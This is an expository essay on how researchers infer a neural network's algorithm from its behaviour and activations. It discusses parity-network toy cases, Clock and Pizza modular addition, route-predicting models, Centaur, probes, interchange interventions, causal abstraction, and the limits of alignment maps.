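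Suppose that, according to one theory, a system encodes an input x as E(x), transforms the result with a process P, and reads off the answer with D. Its output is D(P(E(x))). Let f be any recoding of the system's representations that a machine can both carry out and undo. According to a rival theory, the system stores f(E(x)), undoes the recoding to apply P, recodes the result, and undoes the recoding again to apply D. The recodings cancel out, so the two theories predict the same output for every input. For example, a calculator could store its numbers as Roman numerals, translate them into Arabic numerals to add them, and translate the total back. It would give the same answers as a calculator that used Arabic numerals throughout.

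Zenon Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth objected that the extra translation takes work, which might affect how long the system needs for different problems. Anderson thought that a theorist could match the times too by assuming fast enough steps. Timing is even less useful for a language model, because nearly all large language models are transformers, which do roughly the same amount of calculation for each token they produce, whether the question is easy or hard. The number of tokens a model writes before it answers does vary, and is closer to a person's response time.

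Anderson's result applies to pairs of a representation and a process. If we know the process from another source, we can again learn about the representation from behaviour.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a lookup table of every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Each time the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because people had done all the thinking when they compiled the table. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

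Block's machine would be far too large to build. If a user types 500 words in an hour and has only ten sensible choices for each word, the machine needs replies for 10⁵⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block's argument, which is about what intelligence is and needs only a machine that is possible in principle. But size does limit how real systems can work. A parity table for every sequence of up to 300 digits would need about 4 × 10⁹⁰ entries, so a network that is reliably right on random sequences of 300 digits can't be storing a separate answer for each one. It could still use a smaller table, storing the answers for all 1,024 ten-digit blocks, then looking up thirty blocks and combining the results.

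Another reply is to test the system on cases that never occurred in training. Success shows that the system isn't simply looking up answers in a table of training examples, but it could still be using a shortcut that also works on the new cases, as the capped counter does on nearly all sixteen-digit sequences. The test is also hard to apply to large language models, because outsiders can rarely check what the training text contained.

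### The Clock and the Pizza

The parity rivals are invented, but *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar case in networks the researchers trained. The task was addition modulo 59, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 58 and subtracting 59 if the total is 59 or more. There are only 3,481 possible questions, so a tester can ask them all. The researchers compared a standard small transformer with a variant in which they held constant the attention mechanism, the part that controls how much each token draws on the others. Both reached perfect accuracy.

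Both networks placed the numbers around circles, like hours on a clock face. According to Zhong and colleagues, the standard network used an algorithm they call the Clock, which adds the two angles. Adding the angles x and y of a and b requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The variant used what they call the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two positions. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the slice of the circle the midpoint falls in.

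The Pizza method has trouble with numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got nothing right at certain differences between a and b. The intact network makes no such errors, so its method can't be identified from its answers.

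Its scores do. Before giving an answer, each network assigns a score to every candidate c. For a single circle, with w setting the spacing of the numbers, the two algorithms predict:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza's extra factor doesn't change which candidate scores highest, but it makes the right answer's score depend on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower values mean stronger dependence. The value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. Behaviour can therefore distinguish the two networks only if it includes the scores as well as the final answers.

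McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both networks use an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several groups together identify one.

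In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks and also examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one classified as a Clock and the other as a Pizza. In both, the inputs to a group of neurons formed the disc-shaped pattern expected from the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

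This is good evidence that the two networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. Their scores still differ in how they depend on a − b, but this is a difference in algorithm only if an algorithm includes that much detail. Anyone who says two systems work the same way should specify which steps have to match.

### Route predictors without a coherent map

Outputs can show more when a system has to keep track of something over many steps. In the parity task, a single 1 and a run of fifteen 1s should be interchangeable, because the final answer is the same whatever digits come next. The capped counter outputs 1 after either. But if another 1 follows, it outputs 0 after the single 1 and 1 after the run of fifteen. Its outputs alone therefore show that it doesn't track only parity.

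In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) used this principle to test networks trained to predict routes through a city, turn by turn. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same continuations. If a network permits a series of turns after one route and rules it out after the other, no street map fits its predictions.

One network had learned from random walks through the streets. It scored 100% when the researchers compared only the next turn after two such routes, but 50% when they compared longer continuations. An evaluator who checked one turn at a time would have concluded that the network had a perfect map. All the route networks did poorly on the longer comparison, and a network trained on shortest routes did worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

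In a parallel experiment with the board game Othello, a network trained on artificially generated games passed the tests, but one trained on championship games did not. This is probably because experts avoid most of the positions the rules allow, so their games contain less evidence about the rules.

A network gives every possible turn some probability, so the researcher must choose how probable a turn has to be to count as permitted, and the exact scores depend on that choice. The networks learned only from routes or games, so their scores don't show how a language model of 2026 would handle a street map. In 2025 some of the same researchers described the same gap in a network that predicted planetary orbits accurately without relying on Newton's law of gravitation.

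### What errors reveal

Systems that succeed on the same cases but are organized differently often fail on different cases, so errors can be more informative than correct answers. An early example is turning statements into questions. A learner who sees "The bird can sing" become "Can the bird sing?" might conclude either that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front or that the main clause's auxiliary does. The two rules give different questions for "The bird that can sing will fly". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the bird that can sing fly?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Can the bird that sing will fly?"

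*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes a 2018 study which found that recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads one word at a time, had learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, other researchers used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on clause structure. The 2018 errors were therefore good evidence about those particular networks, but not about what neural networks can learn.

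GPT-4 favoured probable answers when decoding a simple cipher, as it did when counting letters. Ku and colleagues report that it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when the answer was an improbable string of words. A program that only applied the cipher's rule to each letter would do equally well on both, so GPT-4 wasn't only applying the rule.

Psychologists have long used errors in this way to study vision. People can immediately spot a red shape among blue ones, however many blue ones there are. Finding a red square among red circles and blue squares is harder, and gets harder as more shapes are added. Studies from 2024 found the same contrast in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. These models also counted small numbers of objects accurately and larger numbers badly, much as people do after only a glimpse. They sometimes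 attached the colour of one object to the shape of another, reporting a red circle where the image contained a red square and a blue circle. They made this mistake more often when the objects in an image shared more features.

Ku and colleagues infer that these models represent colour and shape separately and process many objects in parallel, so that the features of different objects interfere. A model with a separate, indivisible code for each object would not be expected to make this pattern of errors. The inference covers only the models that made these errors, and a newer model's errors would need their own analysis. By 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could crop and enlarge parts of an image while it reasoned, which allows a system to inspect objects one by one.

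Researchers can also ask for judgments that have no right answer. Language models, like people, rate two tones as less similar the further apart they are in pitch, except that the rating rises again at an octave. If we place colours on a page so that the distances match GPT-4's similarity ratings, the result resembles the colour wheel. But a model's training text contains many descriptions of octaves and colour wheels, so the ratings may come from those descriptions and not from an internal layout shaped like a wheel. Anderson's argument also applies, because a different layout combined with a different way of comparing its items could produce the same ratings.

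### When a failure counts against a capacity

Suppose a bit-flip network stores its bit as a number close to 0 or 1, and small rounding errors build up until it starts to get parity wrong after several hundred digits. The lookup table fails from the eleventh digit. More precise arithmetic would postpone the network's errors but would not help the table. The network has the competence to compute parity, though its performance breaks down on long sequences, while the table lacks the competence for sequences longer than ten digits.

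Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine a common argument against crediting language models with mental capacities. The argument is that a model with a given capacity would succeed on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough, so failure on some of them should make us less confident that the model has it. They accept this as an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how poorly other explanations account for the failures. Drawing on Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, they list other reasons why a competent model might fail: the test may make extra demands, the model may run out of computational resources, or one internal mechanism may interfere with another.

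Suppose, for example, that we think a model is as likely to have a capacity as to lack it. We give it a test so awkward that a model with the capacity would fail 80% of the time, while a model without it would always fail. If the model fails, the probability that it has the capacity drops only from 50% to 44%. If a model with the capacity would fail just 5% of the time, the same failure lowers the probability to about 5%.

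Language models were once notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a perceptual limitation. Models that write out their reasoning, which became common from late 2024, can spell the word first and usually get the count right. This supports the explanation that models miscounted because they lacked direct access to the letters.

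Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied such extra demands in 2024. They tested language models on analogies, reasoning, word prediction and grammar, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each. For grammar, the more demanding method was to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical, and the less demanding one was to check whether the model gives the sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical version. Models scored lower with the more demanding methods, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Comparing a small model with a large one by a demanding method may therefore exaggerate the difference in what they know.

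Comparisons between people and machines have the same problem, as the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020. Some image classifiers gave the names of everyday objects to pictures that people saw as meaningless patterns. But the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas people could say that the picture showed nothing. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou asked people to guess which label a machine had chosen, the participants were often right.

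Some tests are too unclear for failure to mean much. Futrell and Mahowald discuss one in which "glart" means both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing, and the task is to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. They are professional linguists and weren't sure of the answer themselves. When they tried the test on Claude Opus 4.6, its response matched the answer the test's designers wanted and included the caveat that this depended on how the verb worked.

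However, if any failure can be blamed on task demands, no result could count as evidence that a system lacks a capacity. Researchers who blame a task demand should predict what would happen without it, and then remove it. For letter counting, they can put spaces between the letters so that the model receives each one separately. If the model still miscounts, tokenization does not fully explain the failure. Successes need the same scrutiny, because a hint in the question or a familiar format can raise a score without changing the underlying ability.

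### Centaur and the step from prediction to cognition

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, or trained it further, on Psych-101, a dataset of more than ten million human choices from 160 experiments, written out as text. Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, concentrating on one experiment that was important to the original case.

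In the two-step task, a player chooses between two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. On arrival the player chooses between two aliens, either of whom may hand over treasure, and the chances of treasure drift slowly. If a rare flight leads to treasure, a player who repeats whatever was rewarded will take the same ship again, while a player who uses the layout of the game will switch to the ship that usually flies to that planet. People vary in how much they rely on each strategy. Centaur shows a similar spread in simulated games, and it still predicts people's choices well when a story about magic carpets replaces the one about spaceships.

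Da Pelo and colleagues reply that developers trained Centaur to match human choices, so a close match is no surprise and doesn't show that it reaches them as people do. They call the step from human-level performance to a human-like mechanism the "ascription fallacy". To show how little the match establishes, they gave five other language models information about the task's rewards, without any training on Psych-101, and compared their predictions with the results published for Centaur. The penalty is the −log p used in training language models, averaged over choices. The last column converts it into the typical probability that each system gave to what the person actually did:

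| Predictor | Average penalty | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 | 56% |
| Psychologists' model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning | 0.63 | 53% |
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |

The five models come close to Centaur, but Da Pelo and colleagues warn against treating the figures as equivalent. They estimated the five models' probabilities by sampling each model's answers repeatedly, whereas Centaur's come directly from the model. By their approximate test, four of the five did significantly worse than Centaur. When they removed information about the current trial's reward from the material supplied to two of the models, the penalties rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the penalty for a coin toss. The good fit may therefore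 depend heavily on information that a player didn't have when choosing.

Their general point doesn't depend on this experiment. Systems organized in different ways can make the same choices, so Centaur's fit to the data doesn't show how it is organized. Response times don't provide separate evidence of this. Binz and colleagues found that people respond more slowly when Centaur is less certain what they will choose. But people generally take longer over choices that could go either way, so any model with accurate choice probabilities would show the same pattern, however it arrived at those probabilities.

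Da Pelo and colleagues also argue that Centaur's mechanism is unlike a person's, but they claim more than they have shown. They deny that it learns from feedback, on the grounds that its weights stay fixed during the task. But language models can improve at a task through in-context learning, using examples in their input without any change to their weights. Centaur could be updating its estimate of each alien in its activations. They also deny that it plans, on the grounds that it has no explicit representation of where the ships usually fly. They infer this claim about Centaur's organization from its architecture, and have not looked for such a representation in its activations.

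Whether Centaur is a theory of cognition depends partly on what a theory is for. Its predictions can show how much of human choice existing theories fail to capture, and Binz and colleagues used them this way to improve a model of decision-making. Futrell and Mahowald defend a similar role for language models in linguistics, where researchers can use the models to form hypotheses about how people might process language but must test those hypotheses against other evidence. A theory of how people choose has to specify which representations and steps they use, and Centaur's predictions don't establish this.

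More behavioural tests could still narrow the options if they test features where Centaur and people might differ. Memory is a good candidate, because Centaur receives the whole history of a session as text, while people can keep only three or four items in mind at once. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested this in 2025 and reported that Centaur could repeat back as many as 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven.

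## What measurements inside the network show about how it is organized

A network that flips a bit and a network that counts 1s in a cycle of four give the same output for every sequence, but their activations differ. Anyone who has a network's weights can record all of its activations and change any of them, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Researchers mainly use this access to read variables off the activations and to change activations to see what happens to the output.

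### Reading a variable with a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations. To look for the parity bit, a researcher runs the parity network on many sequences, records the list of activations h after each one, and labels each record with the correct parity. A linear probe, the simplest kind, predicts 1 when w · h + b is above zero. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that the predictions match the labels as often as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on new sequences. A linear probe can find the bit even if the network spreads it over many units.

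Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that research with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. These researchers built a large catalogue of information that networks contain, and others later used probes to look for board positions in a network trained on Othello. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information.

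A probe may calculate a variable that the network never calculated. If a network only copies its ten input digits into ten units, for example, a probe with ten hidden units can calculate their parity from the copy and score 100%. A linear probe can't do this, because no weighted sum separates sequences with an odd number of 1s from those with an even number, even for two digits (01 and 10 against 00 and 11). Finding parity with a linear probe is therefore better evidence that the network calculated it. But a linear probe can still calculate some variables from the copy, such as the number of 1s, which is the sum of the digits.

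In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorization. Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, the researcher gives every word a random tag and keeps it fixed, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that gets 97% of the real tags and 90% of the random ones right has a selectivity of 7 points, and much of its success on the real task could also come from memorization.

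Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, a 2018 language model, were not selective. Probes on its first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. Someone who compared only accuracies might have picked the wrong layer as the one that encodes parts of speech.

This kind of control task detects a probe that memorizes labels but can miss one that calculates the variable itself. The probe with ten hidden units has only 121 adjustable numbers, too few to memorize random labels for all 1,024 ten-digit sequences. It would do badly on the control task and perfectly on parity, and so look highly selective. To check for this, a researcher can train the same probe on the raw input, or on the activations of a network with random weights. If the probe does just as well there, its accuracy is no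 evidence that training taught the network anything about the variable.

### Swapping activations between inputs

A network may compute a variable without using it. Suppose someone adds a unit to the bit-flip network that switches on whenever the last two digits match, but gives it no outgoing connections. A probe could read this unit perfectly, but deleting the unit would never change the network's output.

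An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses the information stored in part of its activations. It replaces those activations on one input, the base, with the ones produced by another input, the donor. Suppose the parity network has read 1, 0, 0, so its bit is 1, and is about to read another 1, which would normally make it output 0. The researcher runs the network separately on 1, 1, 0, which leaves the bit at 0, and copies the value of the unit thought to hold that bit into the first run. If the unit does store the parity, the network will output 1 after reading the next 1. Copying the idle unit instead leaves the output at 0.

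Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, define interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps that turn out as a proposed algorithm predicts. In simplified notation:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[N(b ← s) = A(b ← s)]

The sum runs over all pairs of a base b and a donor s in the dataset D. N(b ← s) is the network's output on b after the swap, and A(b ← s) is the algorithm's output after swapping its corresponding variable. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

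The score needs a baseline. In random pairs of sequences, the base and the donor have the same parity half the time, and then the algorithm predicts no change. Swapping the idle unit would therefore score 50% without affecting the output.

### Why the counter passes too

The same test works on the capped counter. After 1, 0, 0 its count is 1, and after 1, 1, 0 it is 2. If we copy the 2 into the first run and then enter a 1, the count becomes 3 and the output is 1, as the bit-flip algorithm predicts. This works as long as the count never has to go above 15.

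The swap succeeds because the bit flip is a coarser description of the counter. If we group all the even counts together and call them 0, and group all the odd counts together and call them 1, then each 1 in the input moves the counter from one group to the other. Causal abstraction is the general name for this relation between a network and an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as:

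τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to the matching intervention on the algorithm, Run computes the values of all the variables after an intervention, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The condition requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as making the matching intervention on the algorithm. The alignment map is the part of the translation that specifies which activations count as which value of a variable.

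For the counter, τ maps a count n to its remainder when divided by 2. For n up to 14, a new 1 changes n to n + 1 and flips the remainder, so the condition holds. It fails at n = 15, where a new 1 leaves the count at 15 and the remainder at 1, but the bit-flip algorithm gives 0.

The relation doesn't hold in the other direction, because the counter's algorithm has sixteen values and a network with two states can't have a different state for each. A probe can determine whether the counter has received one 1 or three, because the counter's state differs between the two cases. No probe can do this for the bit-flip network, which is in the same state after 1 as after 1, 1, 1.

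These swaps also had to succeed for a simpler reason. The count is everything the counter carries forward, so replacing it puts the network in the state it would have reached by reading the donor's digits. If the network gives correct outputs for the donor's digits followed by the remaining digits, the swap can't fail. The lookup table passes for the same reason on sequences of up to ten digits. Swapping a network's whole state therefore shows nothing that correct outputs hadn't already shown, and an informative swap has to replace only part of the state.

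For sequences of up to ten digits, the three candidates compare as follows:

| Measurement | Bit flip | Capped counter | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole state and predict the new parity | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Decode the number of 1s | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Decode the order of the digits | fails | fails | succeeds |

Pîslar and colleagues had the same kind of uninformative success with a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model from 2019, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then asked which intermediate quantities each layer contained. Suppose the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the donor is 5 + 1 + 7. If a layer has already added the first two numbers, replacing the base's sum of 5 with the donor's sum of 6 should change the answer from 9 to 10. If the layer holds only the total of all three numbers, a swap should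 change the answer to 13.

The three separate numbers could be found up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the total remained. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sum of any other pair, perhaps because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, but it never fitted perfectly. Only the hypothesis of a single variable for the total was perfectly accurate at every layer. It was accurate even in the early layers, before any addition had taken place, because a swap that carries over all the information about the donor's numbers also carries over their total.

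### Finding a variable that no unit stores

In a hand-built network, a variable can have its own units. Geiger and colleagues describe such a network for a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The network receives two pairs of items and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in either both matching or both differing. To compare the first pair, x₁ and x₂, one unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The two units have equal activations only if the items match. Copying both units' activations from one input to another should therefore transfer the answer to "does the first pair match?"

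Trained networks rarely store each value in a separate group of units. In an earlier experiment, Geiger and others trained a network on this task and found no group of units that stored the answer for one pair. They did find the answer after rotating the layer's activations, that is, describing the same points with different axes. In this method, called distributed alignment search, the researcher rotates the activations, swaps one or more of the new coordinates, rotates back, and lets the network continue. The method adjusts the rotation until the swaps succeed as often as possible.

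Searching for an alignment map makes it possible to find variables that a network spreads over many units. But the search optimizes the map to make the test succeed, which raises the same worry as a powerful probe.

### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of one small network would pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is parity for two digits. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. One way is to combine "at least one" with "not both", as the three-unit bit flip does. Another is to check separately for "the first and not the second" and "the second and not the first".

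They first searched for circuits by testing every possible part of the network with the rest deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way to read its units as logic gates that was consistent with the units' activations. This gave 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where interchange interventions matched them perfectly. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

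Part of the excess comes from the ambiguity in Shagrir's device, because the same unit can often be read as AND or as OR, depending on the cut-off between 0 and 1. Another part comes from redundancy, since a network can contain several sets of units that would each be enough on their own. If a set still works after everything else is removed, that doesn't show that the intact network relies on it.

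Méloux and colleagues found that the problem grew with network size in the range they could search, even though tests can exclude little when a network has only four possible inputs. When they increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. A full search of a large language model is infeasible, so nobody knows how many valid circuits it would yield.

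Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if their purpose is to predict or control the network. This seems right for someone who wants to change an output and has found a swap that does it. But the claim that a network computes "at least one" before "not both" is about its organization, and the other algorithms compete with it. A perfect score doesn't support the claim until the researcher has tried those algorithms on the same network. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough to choose between the algorithms, since it is hard to justify rejecting one because it needs one more unit.

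### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

In those experiments the network at least computed XOR. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network.

Two assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that a layer's activations can lead to every possible output. Roughly, an unrestricted map can then recover the input from the activations and compute the value that any algorithm's variable would have for that input, so that the value appears to have been stored in the network. After a swap, the map only has to produce activations that lead to the predicted output. A strict bit-flip network doesn't meet the first assumption, because it keeps only one bit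 of information about the sequence. Transformers generally do produce different activations for different inputs.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated the problem on indirect-object identification, a task in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They trained flexible alignment maps on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all, and interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%. Random networks also reached more than 80% on the task with two pairs of items. At later stages of a model's training, though, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score.

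This last result suggests a control, which is to fit the same kind of map to the same network before training, as one would for a probe. If the score is as high as it is after training, the algorithm came from the map.

Restricting the maps to linear functions blocks this proof, but the restriction needs its own justification, because some networks store information in ways that a linear map misses. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. Sutter and colleagues argue that linear maps may overlook what a network does, but that without the restriction there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

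Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but question what it undermines. They propose a minimal sense of "implements", in which a network implements an algorithm if a suitable map exists between them. Their reason is that such a map lets us control the network by manipulating the algorithm's variables. But many implementations in this sense don't explain anything. One example is a circuit for the two-pairs task that compares the first pair, then works out the final answer directly from all four items. Nothing in the circuit compares the second pair separately. Yet we can define "the second pair matches" as true whenever the result for the first pair equals the final answer. Under this definition, the circuit has a step for the second pair, although setting that step to a chosen value requires rewiring part of the circuit.

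Most people would deny that this circuit compares each pair and then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues attribute this reaction to the view that a good explanation should let us predict what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried. If a child who succeeds with shapes and faces really compares each pair, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell them apart. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether language models would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

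The reply gives researchers a test, which is to fit the alignment map on some inputs and try it on others, including kinds of input that the fitting never covered. For the parity network, they might fit the map on sequences of up to ten digits and try it on sequences of twenty. But accepting the reply also means conceding that "the network implements this algorithm" is a much weaker claim than it sounds when the map is unrestricted. A reported accuracy means little unless the report also states which class of maps the search allowed and which inputs were left out of the fitting.

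### Parasite features

Linear maps can also give a false result. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations and make them behave like a single variable. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and changing the activations along the other changes the output, but the network never connects the two directions.

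In two-digit addition, 27 + 64 = 91 involves carrying a 1, because 7 + 4 is more than 9, while 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If a network stores a "carry" variable and we copy its value from the second problem into the first, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

Suppose a layer holds two independent quantities, c and t. The first, c, is 1 when the units digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise, but later layers never use it. The second, t, is normally 0, and the answer rises or falls by 10 when t rises or falls by 1. A linear map can replace c and t with new coordinates u = c and v = t − c. In the first problem, c = 1 and t = 0, so v = −1. If we copy u = 0 from the second problem and keep v, t becomes u + v = −1 and the answer drops to 81. The swap produces exactly the predicted answer, although this network doesn't use c to carry.

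Sutter and colleagues found what looks like this pattern in how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers. Rotations alone had failed to locate a carry variable. A slightly more flexible linear map found a pair of dimensions where swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. But when the researchers removed these two dimensions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They point out that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on these dimensions for addition.

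The researchers also constructed an implausible case by finding a linear map for another language model, Pythia 1B, through which the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although gender has no such effect in English.

The geometry was different for a genuine feature, ordinary subject-verb agreement. Sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that leads to singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects in the region that leads to plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. High swap accuracy therefore shows that a researcher can control the output through a set of activations. To show that the network normally uses those activations to control the output, the researcher also needs evidence such as this geometry or the effect of removing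 them.

### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

A researcher can avoid learned maps by swapping whole components and finding how few are enough to change the output as predicted. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 recurrent networks they had trained to compute the parity of six binary digits. Each network had six hidden units and reached 100% accuracy. For every set of units, the researchers replaced the activations after three digits with those from another three-digit sequence, the donor. They then let the network read three more digits and checked whether its output matched the parity of the donor's digits and the remaining digits combined. There are only 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations of base, donor and remaining digits, so they could calculate each success rate exactly.

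Circuit size here means the smallest number of a network's units that together succeed more than 90% of the time. Ten of the networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three, and one had a size of four.

They then did the same with six language models that share the architecture of GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. The components here were attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each model has 144 heads and got between 98.9% and 99.8% of the answers right. At the 90% threshold, OpenAI's original model needed three heads, while the other five, which differed only in their random training seed, needed two each. At a 95% threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three.

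The circuit sizes depend on the chosen threshold. In one of the five models, the size at the 95% threshold rose from two to three and then fell back during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. Circuit size is also a property of the implementation, and two networks that both flip a bit can store the bit in different numbers of units. These results therefore don't establish that equally accurate networks follow different algorithms.

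### How many interventions a claim needs

Researchers can't run every possible prompt through a language model, so they estimate a swap's success rate from a sample. He and colleagues worked out how large the sample must be for researchers to assert a claim with a chosen risk of error, α. With α = 0.05, a decision rule may lead them to assert a false claim at most 5% of the time.

Suppose a swap does succeed more than 90% of the time. Call the actual network θ, and let θ′ be a possible network for which the claim is false. After each intervention, we take the natural logarithm of the ratio of the observed outcome's probability under θ to its probability under θ′. Let Λ be the sum of these logarithms when the researcher stops. If each intervention adds D on average, and the researcher makes T of them, the average of Λ is D times the average of T.

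The bound follows in three steps:

1. Suppose the rule is sure to assert the claim in the end when the network is θ. If the network were θ′ instead, the probability of asserting it would be at least the average of e^(−Λ), calculated under θ. This average can't exceed α.
2. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. So e^(−average Λ) ≤ α, and the average of Λ must be at least log(1/α).
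3. Since the average of Λ is D times the average of T, the average number of interventions must be at least log(1/α)/D.

The possible network that is hardest to exclude is the one with the smallest D. D* is the largest that the researcher can make this smallest value by choosing how to divide the interventions among the available kinds. The researcher therefore needs at least log(1/α)/D* interventions on average. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, this is 2.996/0.01, or about 300.

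For a single swap and a threshold of 90%, a D* of about 0.01 corresponds to a true success rate of about 94%. Rates closer to the threshold cost much more:

| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.0102 | about 290 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | about 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.0006 | about 5,230 |

Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the resources a test needs. The tests that He and colleagues ran on the GPT-2 models and on a recurrent network needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

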